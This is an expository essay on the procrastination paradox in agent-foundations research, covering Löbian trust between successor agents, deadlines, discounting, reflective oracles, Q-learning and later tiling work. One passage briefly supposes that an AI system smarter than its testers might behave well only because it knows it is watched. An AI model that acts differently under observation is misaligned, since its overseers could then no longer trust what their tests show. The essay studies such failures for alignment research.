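| The agents do not care when the press comes | A press at time n is worth (1/2)ⁿ | Agent 0 presses |
| Deferring leaves the situation unchanged | Each delay carries a small risk of losing the button | Agent 0 presses |
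| An agent defers whenever it has proved deferring acceptable | An agent presses if pressing is just as good | Agent 0 presses |
| The proof search is long enough | One agent's search stops too early | That agent presses |
| Trust covers the goal sentence | Each theory trusts the next only about "at every time" statements | At least one agent presses |

### A deadline at time 3

Let D(n) be the statement that someone presses at a time from n to 3. Agent n now presses unless Tₙ proves D(n + 1). D(4) is false because there is no time from 4 to 3, and PA can prove this.

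- Agent 3 would need a proof of D(4) in order to defer. T₃ is consistent and refutes D(4), so it has no such proof, and agent 3 presses.
- T₂ trusts T₃, so it proves that D(4) would be true if T₃ proved it. Since D(4) is false, T₂ concludes that T₃ does not prove it and that agent 3 will press. So T₂ proves D(3), and agent 2 defers.
- Agent 1 knows that agent 2 will either press or have a proof of D(3) in T₂. T₁ trusts T₂, so D(2) follows in both cases, and agent 1 defers.
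- Agent 0 defers for the same reason as agent 1.

All three predictions are true, but the agents still wait as long as they can. Agents 0 and 1 use the same argument by cases as they would without a deadline, and it is correct here because agent 3, the last agent, has no one to defer to. With a deadline at time 1,000,000, the first million agents would defer and the last one would press.

If the agents know that there is a deadline but not when it is, and T₀ cannot rule out that time 0 is the last chance, then T₀ cannot prove that someone will press later, so agent 0 presses.

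A deadline does not prevent procrastination in a theory with self-trust. By Löb's theorem, such a theory proves both D(4) and its negation, so agent 3 can find a proof of D(4) and let the deadline pass.

### Rewards that depend on the time

If there is no deadline, but only the first press counts and a press at time n is worth (1/2)ⁿ, agent 0 gets 1 by pressing and at most 1/2 by waiting. PA can prove this without any assumption about the later agents, so a consistent theory cannot prove that waiting is at least as good, and agent 0 presses. A much milder discount, such as one part in a million per step, would have the same effect.

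This result also fails for a theory with self-trust, which proves both that waiting is worth at most half as much as pressing and that it is worth at least as much. If the suggester offers the second proof, the verifier accepts it and the agent waits.

Discounting also makes it easier to trust a successor. Fallenstein and Soares consider agents that compare actions by their total discounted reward over all future time steps. They show that "action a is at least as good as the fallback" is then equivalent to a statement about finite sums: for all times s and t, the reward from a up to time s, plus the most that could still come after s, is at least the reward from the fallback up to time t.

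In the button example, let time t have weight (1/2)ᵗ. The most an agent could still receive after time s, if every later step gave its full weight, is (1/2)ˢ. An agent that presses at once receives 1 in total. An agent that waits has received at most 1/2 by time 2 and can receive at most 1/4 afterward, so its total is at most 3/4. Checking up to time 2 is therefore enough to refute the claim that waiting is as good as pressing at once.

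If the rewards and weights are computable, a calculation can expose any false comparison of this kind, so the limited trust in Fallenstein's series of sound theories covers such comparisons. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that an agent using this series can justify an unlimited number of rewrites to pursue a discounted goal. The original button goal cannot be restated as a discounted goal, because after a million steps without a press the agent could still earn the whole reward.

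Suppose instead that waiting brings a benefit, so that a press at time n is worth n. Each extra step of waiting adds 1, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. Even an agent with perfect knowledge of the future has no best time to press. In the original problem, however, no option is better than pressing immediately, so the failure comes entirely from the agents' reasoning.

If a press at time n is worth n × (1/2)ⁿ, waiting eventually stops being beneficial. The values at times 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 3/8, and they keep falling. Agent 0 defers because pressing would be worth nothing. Agent 2 presses because it could get at most 3/8 by waiting. T₁ trusts T₂ and can therefore prove that agent 2 will press, so agent 1 sees that waiting would not lower the reward and defers. The agents wait two steps and receive the highest possible reward.

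### When waiting changes the situation

The model of Fallenstein and Soares includes a probability that, after an action, the agent will no longer be a separate thing that receives observations and chooses actions. Something in the environment might, for example, damage the computer it runs on. In the button example this probability is 0. Suppose instead that it is 1/1000 at each step, and that the button never gets pressed if this happens. Then

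V(defer) = 0.999 × V(π),

where V(π) is the value of what the agent's policy does next. No value is greater than 1, so deferring is worth at most 0.999 and agent 0 presses. The agent still doesn't care when the press comes, but a delay now makes it less likely to come at all.

Random mistakes have the opposite effect. If every agent that means to defer has an independent 1% chance of pressing the button by accident, someone will press it with probability 1. The chance that none of the first 500 agents does so is below 1%. The prediction that someone will press is then almost certainly true, and waiting is harmless for an agent that does not care when the button is pressed. So the original argument also works only if the agents carry out their decisions perfectly.

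The agents could also add something that changes at each step, such as a counter. Agent 0 starts it at 10, each agent that defers lowers it by 1, and an agent that finds it at 0 has to press. PA proves by induction that if the counter is at k, some agent will press within k steps. This requires no trust in anyone's proofs, and the agents can all keep the same theory, unlike those that start with PA+3 and lose a level at each step. But agent 0 has to choose the limit in advance, or at least an ordinal from which the counter descends.

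### Permission to wait

A proof of B(n + 1) shows only that agent n loses nothing by deferring. Pressing also achieves the goal with certainty, so the two options are tied, and the rule breaks the tie in favor of deferring.

An agent can instead press unless it has a proof that deferring is strictly better. PA proves that nothing is better than a guaranteed press, so an agent with a consistent theory never finds such a proof, and agent 0 presses. Herreshoff's theories are still unsound, because each Tₙ still proves a false instance of B(x), the formula defined by the old rule, but B(x) no longer describes what the agents do.

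Even the order in which an agent considers its options can matter. Suppose an agent goes through a list of actions and takes the first one it can prove will achieve the goal. If "press" comes first, the agent presses, even if its theory trusts itself and is therefore inconsistent. But an inconsistent theory can prove that any action will achieve the goal, so only the order of the list keeps this agent from choosing a bad one. If "cut the button's wires" came first, the agent would do that instead.

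Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 tiling agents also accepted an outcome in which nothing happens. Fallenstein writes the condition on a successor's action b as b → G, meaning that if the successor takes b, the goal G is achieved. A successor that takes no action meets this condition for every b. That is reasonable for a goal like "do not destroy the world", which doing nothing may well achieve, but with the button it allows the outcome the agents are supposed to prevent.

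Requiring a strict improvement gets the button pressed, but it can also block every improvement. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite is better than not rewriting. If it does not rewrite, it continues with the same theory. That theory cannot rule out its own inconsistency, and a machine with an inconsistent theory might accept any policy, including the best possible one. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine cannot prove any action to be strictly better than carrying on as before.

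### Searches that stop too early

If the agent stops searching just before it would find the proof of B(1), it presses the button at time 0. More reasoning power makes the outcome worse here, because the agent then finds the proof and waits.

A short proof search, by contrast, is harmful for FairBot. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) assumes that both copies have enough power to find the necessary proofs. Without that power, each copy would find no proof and defect.

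### A goal with a first press in it

The last assumption in the table is that trust covers the goal sentence. In an online discussion, one reader proposed changing that sentence to "the button is pressed at some time and not just before" and replacing the inference from "provable" to "true" with a rule that moves a proof from one time step to the next. The reader hoped that an agent would then notice that its successors could keep proving the same thing without anyone pressing the button.

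A reply in the same discussion pointed out that such a rule cannot hold for all statements. It would let us infer "there is a t such that t + 1 = 0", which is false of the natural numbers, from the true statement "there is a t such that t = 0". The rule might be safe for the goal sentence alone, but then the paradox returns.

The new goal, G, is that someone presses the button at some time t and no one pressed it at time t − 1. The agent considers building a successor that acts only on proofs of G.

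- If the successor presses, G is true, because the agent itself did not press just before.
- If the successor does not press, it has a proof of G. The rule turns this into "there is a time t such that someone presses at t + 1 and no one presses at t".
- That statement also implies G, so the agent expects G to be true in both cases and defers.

The new goal is hardly different from the old one. If the button starts unpressed and anyone ever presses it, there is a first press, and no one pressed it just before that. PA can prove this, so any theory that proves one version of the goal also proves the other.

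### The missing base case

Another reader diagnosed the paradox as an induction without a base case. The inductive step in the button argument goes backward in time, from a press at time n + 1 or later to a press at time n or later. A base case would be a particular time at which an agent presses, and the argument never provides one.

To make the diagnosis exact, recall the equation from step 2, which has two solutions when nobody presses:

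B(n) exactly if Press(n) or B(n + 1).

The same ambiguity arises after a last press. If agent 5 presses and no later agent does, the equation makes B(0) to B(5) true, but B(6) and everything after it can be either all true or all false. The equation has a single solution only if infinitely many agents press.

When nobody presses, only the solution with every B(n) false is correct. We can find it by starting with every B(n) marked false and changing a mark to true only when a press requires it. A press at time n changes B(n), which then changes B(n − 1), and so on down to B(0). Without a press, every mark stays false. If we instead start with every B(n) marked true and change only the marks that violate the equation, no mark changes, and we reach the wrong solution, as the agents do.

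Strictly speaking, every step within the theory is valid, including the inference to a later press, which the reader called invalid. The error is in step 3, the trust axiom, which for Herreshoff's agents takes the form "if Tₙ₊₁ proves B(n + 2), then B(n + 2)". Tₙ₊₁ does prove B(n + 2), but B(n + 2) is false, so the axiom is false. The missing base case explains how anyone could have believed it.

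The same gap appears when we ask whether the theories are sound. The axioms of Tₙ are those of PA, which are true, plus axioms to the effect that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. So Tₙ is sound if and only if Tₙ₊₁ is, which holds whether all the theories are sound or none are. Someone who checked each theory on the assumption that the next one was sound would find nothing wrong, yet the Procrastination Theorem shows that all the theories are unsound.

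Fallenstein's series avoids this gap, because the soundness of its theories follows from their consistency, which has a separate proof.

A gap of this kind does not always lead to a wrong answer. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that two copies of FairBot always cooperate, although mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. As with the button, the proof selects one of two possible outcomes, but here it also causes that outcome.

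### The same gap with a reflective oracle

Another version of the paradox uses probabilities instead of proofs. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that takes a program and a number p, and answers whether the program returns 1 with a probability greater than p. The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer either way, even at random.

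This freedom lets the oracle handle a program that asks whether it returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". The oracle answers "yes" half the time, so the program returns 1 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's rules.

In the button problem, program Aₙ returns 1 if agent n presses, and program Bₙ is meant to return 1 if agent n or a later agent presses. Agent n consults the oracle about Bₙ₊₁. The agent must press if Bₙ₊₁ returns 1 with probability below 1, and may press or defer if that probability is exactly 1.

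Bₙ cannot simply run all the agents until one of them presses, because it would run forever if none did. It uses the oracle instead. Consider a program that runs Aₙ and Bₙ₊₁ and returns 1 if either of them does. Without running this program, Bₙ produces an output with the same probabilities:

1. It asks the oracle whether the probability of a 1 is above 1/2, and tosses a coin.
2. On heads it stops, and returns 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no".
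3. On tails it asks about 3/4 if the last answer was "yes", or about 1/4 if it was "no", and tosses again. It keeps halving the range in this way until the coin lands heads.

This takes two tosses on average, but Bₙ no longer has to find an agent that presses.

The oracle must nevertheless give every Bₙ a probability of 1. Suppose it gave B₅ a probability of 0.9. B₅ returns 1 whenever B₆ would, so B₆'s probability could be at most 0.9. Agent 5 would then have to press, and B₅ would return 1 with certainty, which contradicts the 0.9. The same argument excludes every probability below 1 for every Bₙ.

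Once all the Bₙ have probability 1, the rule allows each agent to press or not. All of them may press, or only agent 7, or none. The oracle may therefore answer that someone is certain to press and also, for each agent, that it is certain not to press.

If nobody presses, Bₙ has the same probability as Bₙ₊₁, so all the Bₙ share one probability, which could be any value from 0 to 1. Only 0 would be correct, but if the probability were 0, every agent would have to press. So if nobody presses, the oracle must be wrong about it, and the rules allow this.

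The problem would be worse if the agents knew whether any later agent would press and had to defer whenever one would. Agent n would then press exactly when no later agent did. If nobody ever pressed, agent 0 would have to press. If agent n pressed, no later agent could press, but then agent n + 1 would have no press after it and would have to press. No pattern of presses satisfies this rule. Stephen Yablo described the same contradiction for an endless list of sentences, each of which denies that any later sentence is true. The button agents avoid it only because they act on proofs or on the oracle's answers, both of which can be wrong about the button.

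One suggested remedy for the oracle version is to allow only goals, such as discounted ones, for which sufficiently late actions make little difference. If a press at time n is worth (1/2)ⁿ, a mistake about everything after time 20 changes the outcome's value by less than one millionth. The same mistake can make a plan worth 0 appear to be worth 1 if a press is worth 1 whenever it happens.

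## Does a failure that needs endless time matter?

The paradox assumes that there is always another agent to pass the task to. One reader of the online post on reflective oracles, the imaginary devices from the previous section, asked whether passing it on could lead to bad actions in any real, finite setting. The reader suspected that the problem came from infinity itself, since similar puzzles often arise when agents can wait as long as they like. Many methods of reasoning fail on infinite problems, and the reader was inclined to think it unreasonable to demand correct answers on them.

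### Finite worlds and endless plans

A finite universe would not be enough to get the button pressed, though another reader thought it would. Each agent decides by what it can prove about later agents, so if the agents' theories describe an endless future, they will all defer, even if the world ends at time 1,000. They avoid this failure only if their theories also describe the end, as in the example with a deadline at time 3, where the last agent knows it is the last and presses.

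Treating endless time as the limit of longer and longer deadlines doesn't help either. With any known deadline, however late, the agents wait until the last moment and then press, so the plan has the full value of 1. But the agent at any fixed time defers once the deadline is late enough, so in the limit nobody ever presses and the value drops to 0.

One participant in the discussion replied instead that, even in an infinite situation, a person sees immediately that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it now. On this view, the formal theory misses some part of good human reasoning, which we should understand before we rely on an AI's reasoning. The participant took this to be the explanation in *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Soares.

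This reply is convincing for the button because the problem has an obvious right answer. In a variant where pressing at time n is worth n, no time is best, so nobody can blame a method for failing to find one. The person presumably notices that every step looks the same, so deciding to wait now means deciding to wait always. An agent with a clock could also plan to press at time 5, and the plan would work.

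### Goals that do not fade with time

The post's author agreed that the problem was agents endlessly leaving the task to their successors, and thought that discounting, or any other rule under which very late events hardly matter, would probably solve it. But the author was unsure whether we want such a rule, and asked whether there is any time t such that a wonderful human civilization that lasts t steps and then dies is almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely.

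Discounting implies that there is a point after which almost nothing matters. If each step counts for one percent less than the one before, everything after step 1,000 is worth about 1/23,000 of the total, so the end of civilization at that point would barely reduce the total. A discount of one part in a million per step only moves the point to about step ten million. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to find a way for agents to handle goals that don't lose value over time.

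The goal of survival does not itself lead to procrastination, though. Fallenstein's series of sound theories can handle a goal of the form "civilization is alive at every time" without discounting, provided a calculation can check whether civilization is alive at any given time. Procrastination is a problem again for a goal such as "at some time people settle another star system, and they are safe from then on", because an agent can always leave the settling to its successor.

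### Trust that runs in a circle

An agent can leave the work of checking an action's safety to another agent even when the two are not part of a long series. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a MIRI summer workshop, describes an agent that faces a hard decision and sees a copy of itself act in the same situation. The agent can prove that the copy takes only provably safe actions, so it would save effort by taking the same action without working out why it is safe.

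A commenter objected that this shortcut could justify anything. Suppose a perfect predictor tells the agent it is about to take action a. The agent knows it takes only safe actions, so it concludes that a is safe and takes it, whatever a is. The summary's author then added the condition that the copy must have decided on its own, or that a chain of copies must at least lead back to one that did. The commenter's general rule was that some particular version of the agent must have done the checking. Two copies that imitate each other break this rule even if there is no future, because neither has checked the action.

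Agents that do not trust each other would avoid all these failures, and according to the oracle post, such agents do press the button. But trust is useful in ordinary, finite situations. The workshop summary gives the example of an agent that proves a difficult statement, writes it in a notebook and reads it a week later. The agent can infer from the note that it once proved the statement, but by Löb's theorem it cannot in general infer that the statement is true. Its designers will want to let it trust the notebook, and the button is then a useful test of whether they have allowed too much trust.

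### Agents that do not act on proofs

A second objection is that real agents will not base their actions on formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares reply that the informal argument only requires an agent to trust its successor enough. As evidence, they cite the system by Christiano and colleagues, which uses probabilities and fails in almost the same way.

One such system is limited evidence, and MIRI's researchers did not claim much more. In their 2013 paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not predict that the Löbian obstacle would block AI. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares say that results about proofs are not guaranteed to carry over to realistic agents. They are more hopeful about the procrastination paradox, for the same reasons as before.

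They chose proofs because the usual models of a rational agent leave out the problem they wanted to study. Backward induction, for example, finds the best action in every situation that could arise at the last step and then works back to the present. This assumes away the difference between an agent and its smarter successor.

They also explain why they wanted more than good test results. A system that improves itself many times may end up very different from the one its designers checked, and its final behavior depends on how well the first version reasoned about its successors. A system smarter than its testers might also behave well only because it knows they are watching. If the designers know only that a system reasons well in most cases, Fallenstein and Soares think it prudent to check how well it reasons about changing itself.

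Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, use chess to defend unrealistic models more generally. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution that searches the tree of all continuations. No computer can build the full tree, but it would be hard to justify a practical shortcut without knowing the ideal it approximates. Soares and Fallenstein concede that in many fields the applications came before the theory. The comparison is also imperfect, because searching the full tree gives the right moves, whereas nobody has shown that trust in proofs is the ideal that a practical agent should approximate.

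### The critics of work on Löb's theorem

In another online discussion, a graduate student in machine learning called the Löbian obstacle a misguided problem. People predict their own future behavior well enough despite Löb's theorem, and the student had seen no argument that AI systems would be different. People also routinely prove facts about programs, although no method works for every program.

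A defender of MIRI's work answered that the obstacle arises even for the most trivial change, if the agent approves the change because the new version will act only on proofs, so the difficulty of analyzing programs is not the cause. The defender added that people often fail to predict their own behavior even when they are not rewriting their own minds.

The defender then asked the student to imagine being a computer emulation of a brain that tries to become more intelligent through billions of small changes while keeping its values. With ordinary careful reasoning, the emulation would either let a disastrous change through or realize that it could not be confident enough to make so many. If the risks are independent, it must keep the risk of disaster below about one in 100 billion per change to have a 99% chance of getting through a billion changes. The defender knew of no way except formal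 proof to achieve this for most of the changes. This argument supports using proofs about programs, but it does not show that the agent must approve its successor by trusting proofs that the successor has yet to find.

The student proposed a method that avoids such trust. The agent divides the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, records every transition that might occur between groups, and checks the resulting diagram. The agent can choose changes to itself that are easy to check this way.

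The method gives the right answer for the button. It needs only two groups, "pressed" and "not pressed". Since the successor might defer, the diagram has an arrow from "not pressed" back to itself, and the world could follow that arrow forever. The check therefore does not show that waiting leads to a press, so an agent that waits only after a successful check will press the button. But the agent presses because it ignores how its successor reasons, and for the same reason it cannot rely on a successor that knows more than the diagram contains.

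In the same discussion, Christiano agreed that MIRI had overstated the importance of his result, but he did not think people's ability to predict themselves made the problem less interesting. He argued that no known formal framework captures reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality".

### Reviews for a funder

*Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains similar doubts. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, asked outside experts and its own reviewers to assess the papers. One of the papers, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, implements trust between successive versions of a system in HOL, a logic for computer-checked proofs. The implementation supports any finite number of levels of trust, but more levels require stronger assumptions about infinite sets.

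The external reviewer knew of no earlier general-purpose system that could support any chosen number of levels of such reasoning, and recommended further work. The reviewer also noted that the authors had not tried the method on an actual self-updating program.

Both internal reviewers doubted that practical AI would face this problem. The first reviewer thought a system that reasons with probabilities could judge its own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use to judge theirs. This reviewer also expected designers to train systems to reason well and then observe how reliable they are. Still, the reviewer thought that anyone who considered the matter settled had probably not engaged with the case for the research, and rated the work about as promising as other proposals on AI safety.

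The second internal reviewer rated it less promising than usual and saw easier ways around the obstacle, even for agents that do use proofs. The reviewer suggested that designers could add enough levels of trust for any finite number of successors, or let the agent improve separate parts of itself while each part keeps some simple property. The first suggestion amounts to the descending chain of theories, which gets the button pressed but limits the number of handovers in advance.

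Another MIRI paper, about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, gives guarantees about what a system will do eventually, given enough time to think. A system could satisfy them and still be certain of something it had not proved, as long as it would correct the mistake later. A reviewer of the paper wanted to know whether a particular system behaves reasonably after a finite amount of thought. The button agents illustrate this concern, because nothing that happens at any finite time can refute their promise that the button will eventually be pressed.

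The same reviewer preferred research on methods in use, such as Q-learning, which is a popular way to train agents with rewards but tends to overestimate the value of situations. Q-learning uses no proofs, but without discounting it can fail at the button too. It keeps an estimate of each action's value. After an action, it moves that action's estimate toward the reward received plus the highest estimate for the next step.

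Suppose pressing a button gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while waiting gives no reward. The agent correctly estimates the value of pressing as 1 but starts with an estimate of 2 for waiting. It waits, receives nothing, and moves its estimate for waiting toward the highest estimate for the next step, which is also 2. The estimate never changes, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate waits forever. If future rewards are discounted by one percent per step and each new estimate replaces the old one, the estimate for waiting falls to 1.98, then to about 1.96, and drops below 1 after 69 waits, at which point the agent presses the button. Designers also often add occasional random actions so that the agent explores, and these would eventually make it press the button too. The mistake can therefore occur in an agent that doesn't use logical reasoning, but common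 engineering choices prevent it.

### Trust in successors in 2025 and 2026

Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when it has the opportunity, given a fixed set of possible modifications. This definition covers an agent and its later self, a human who relies on an AI system, and an AI system that lets humans make their own decisions.

Their agents use updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand. In one version, the agent compares policies, each of which specifies a response to every possible observation. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same outward behavior without it. If only outward behavior affects the outcome, the two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

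This agent would solve the button problem by comparing "always wait", worth 0, with policies worth 1. But Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with the result, because a single calculation fixes all the decisions and no decision has to rely on a later one.

In the other version, the agent chooses its response to each observation separately and does not know its other responses. If every time step looks the same, it still presses, because there is only one observation and waiting now means waiting every time, as a person sees at once. A clock can bring the problem back, because the agent then makes a separate choice for each time. Suppose it treats its choice at every other time as a fair coin toss. It is then certain that it will press at some other time, so waiting now seems to be worth 1, the same as pressing. The rule therefore allows it to wait now and, by the same reasoning, at every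 other time.

The procrastinating agent even meets the definition of trusting its later selves. It could modify itself to press the button at some later time, but it sees nothing to gain because it is already certain that the button will be pressed. The theorems do not address the button case, and they establish only that an agent has no strict preference for modifying itself, which is true even of an agent that never presses the button.

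Demski and colleagues exclude some endless processes by assuming that their decision problems contain no loops of self-modification that never settle on a definite behavior. This assumption still allows the button agents, which leave their code unchanged when they defer. The strongest theorem requires that each self-modification change only one response and not force further modifications. They hope to relax this restriction but expect some limits to remain, especially for agents that learn. An agent cannot learn from experience whether an endless chain of self-modifications was a good idea, because it never observes the full result.

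They also consider another of their assumptions rather strong. The agent must value its later choice as highly as if it already knew which action was best. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to their paper, allows the agent to underestimate this value and proves that, under certain conditions, the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

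This does not settle the button case either. The proof relies on the agent observing rewards each round and comparing them with its estimates. An agent that keeps putting off the press sees no reward in any round, whether or not a press is still to come. The average error can also shrink to zero while mistakes go on forever, as long as they become rare. With an error of 1 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the average after a million rounds is 0.00002. However, one part of the paper requires the agent to explore its environment in order to guarantee the best outcome. An agent that has to try every action would eventually press the button, whatever it believed about its successors.

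Demski has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem because he thinks that results about probabilities can be strong enough and that expected value describes agents better. He knew of no other earlier researcher who was still working on tiling. But using probabilities is not enough to make an agent press the button, as the system by Christiano and colleagues showed.

Some work on the subject still relies on proofs. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that every change a program makes to itself should carry a proof, and sees new opportunities for this in the progress of program verification and large language models. The aim is to prove properties of a system that can change itself while it runs. Whether such a system could put off pressing the button depends on what its proofs may assume. If a proof may assume that proofs the next version has not yet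 found will be correct, each version can pass the task on with a valid proof.
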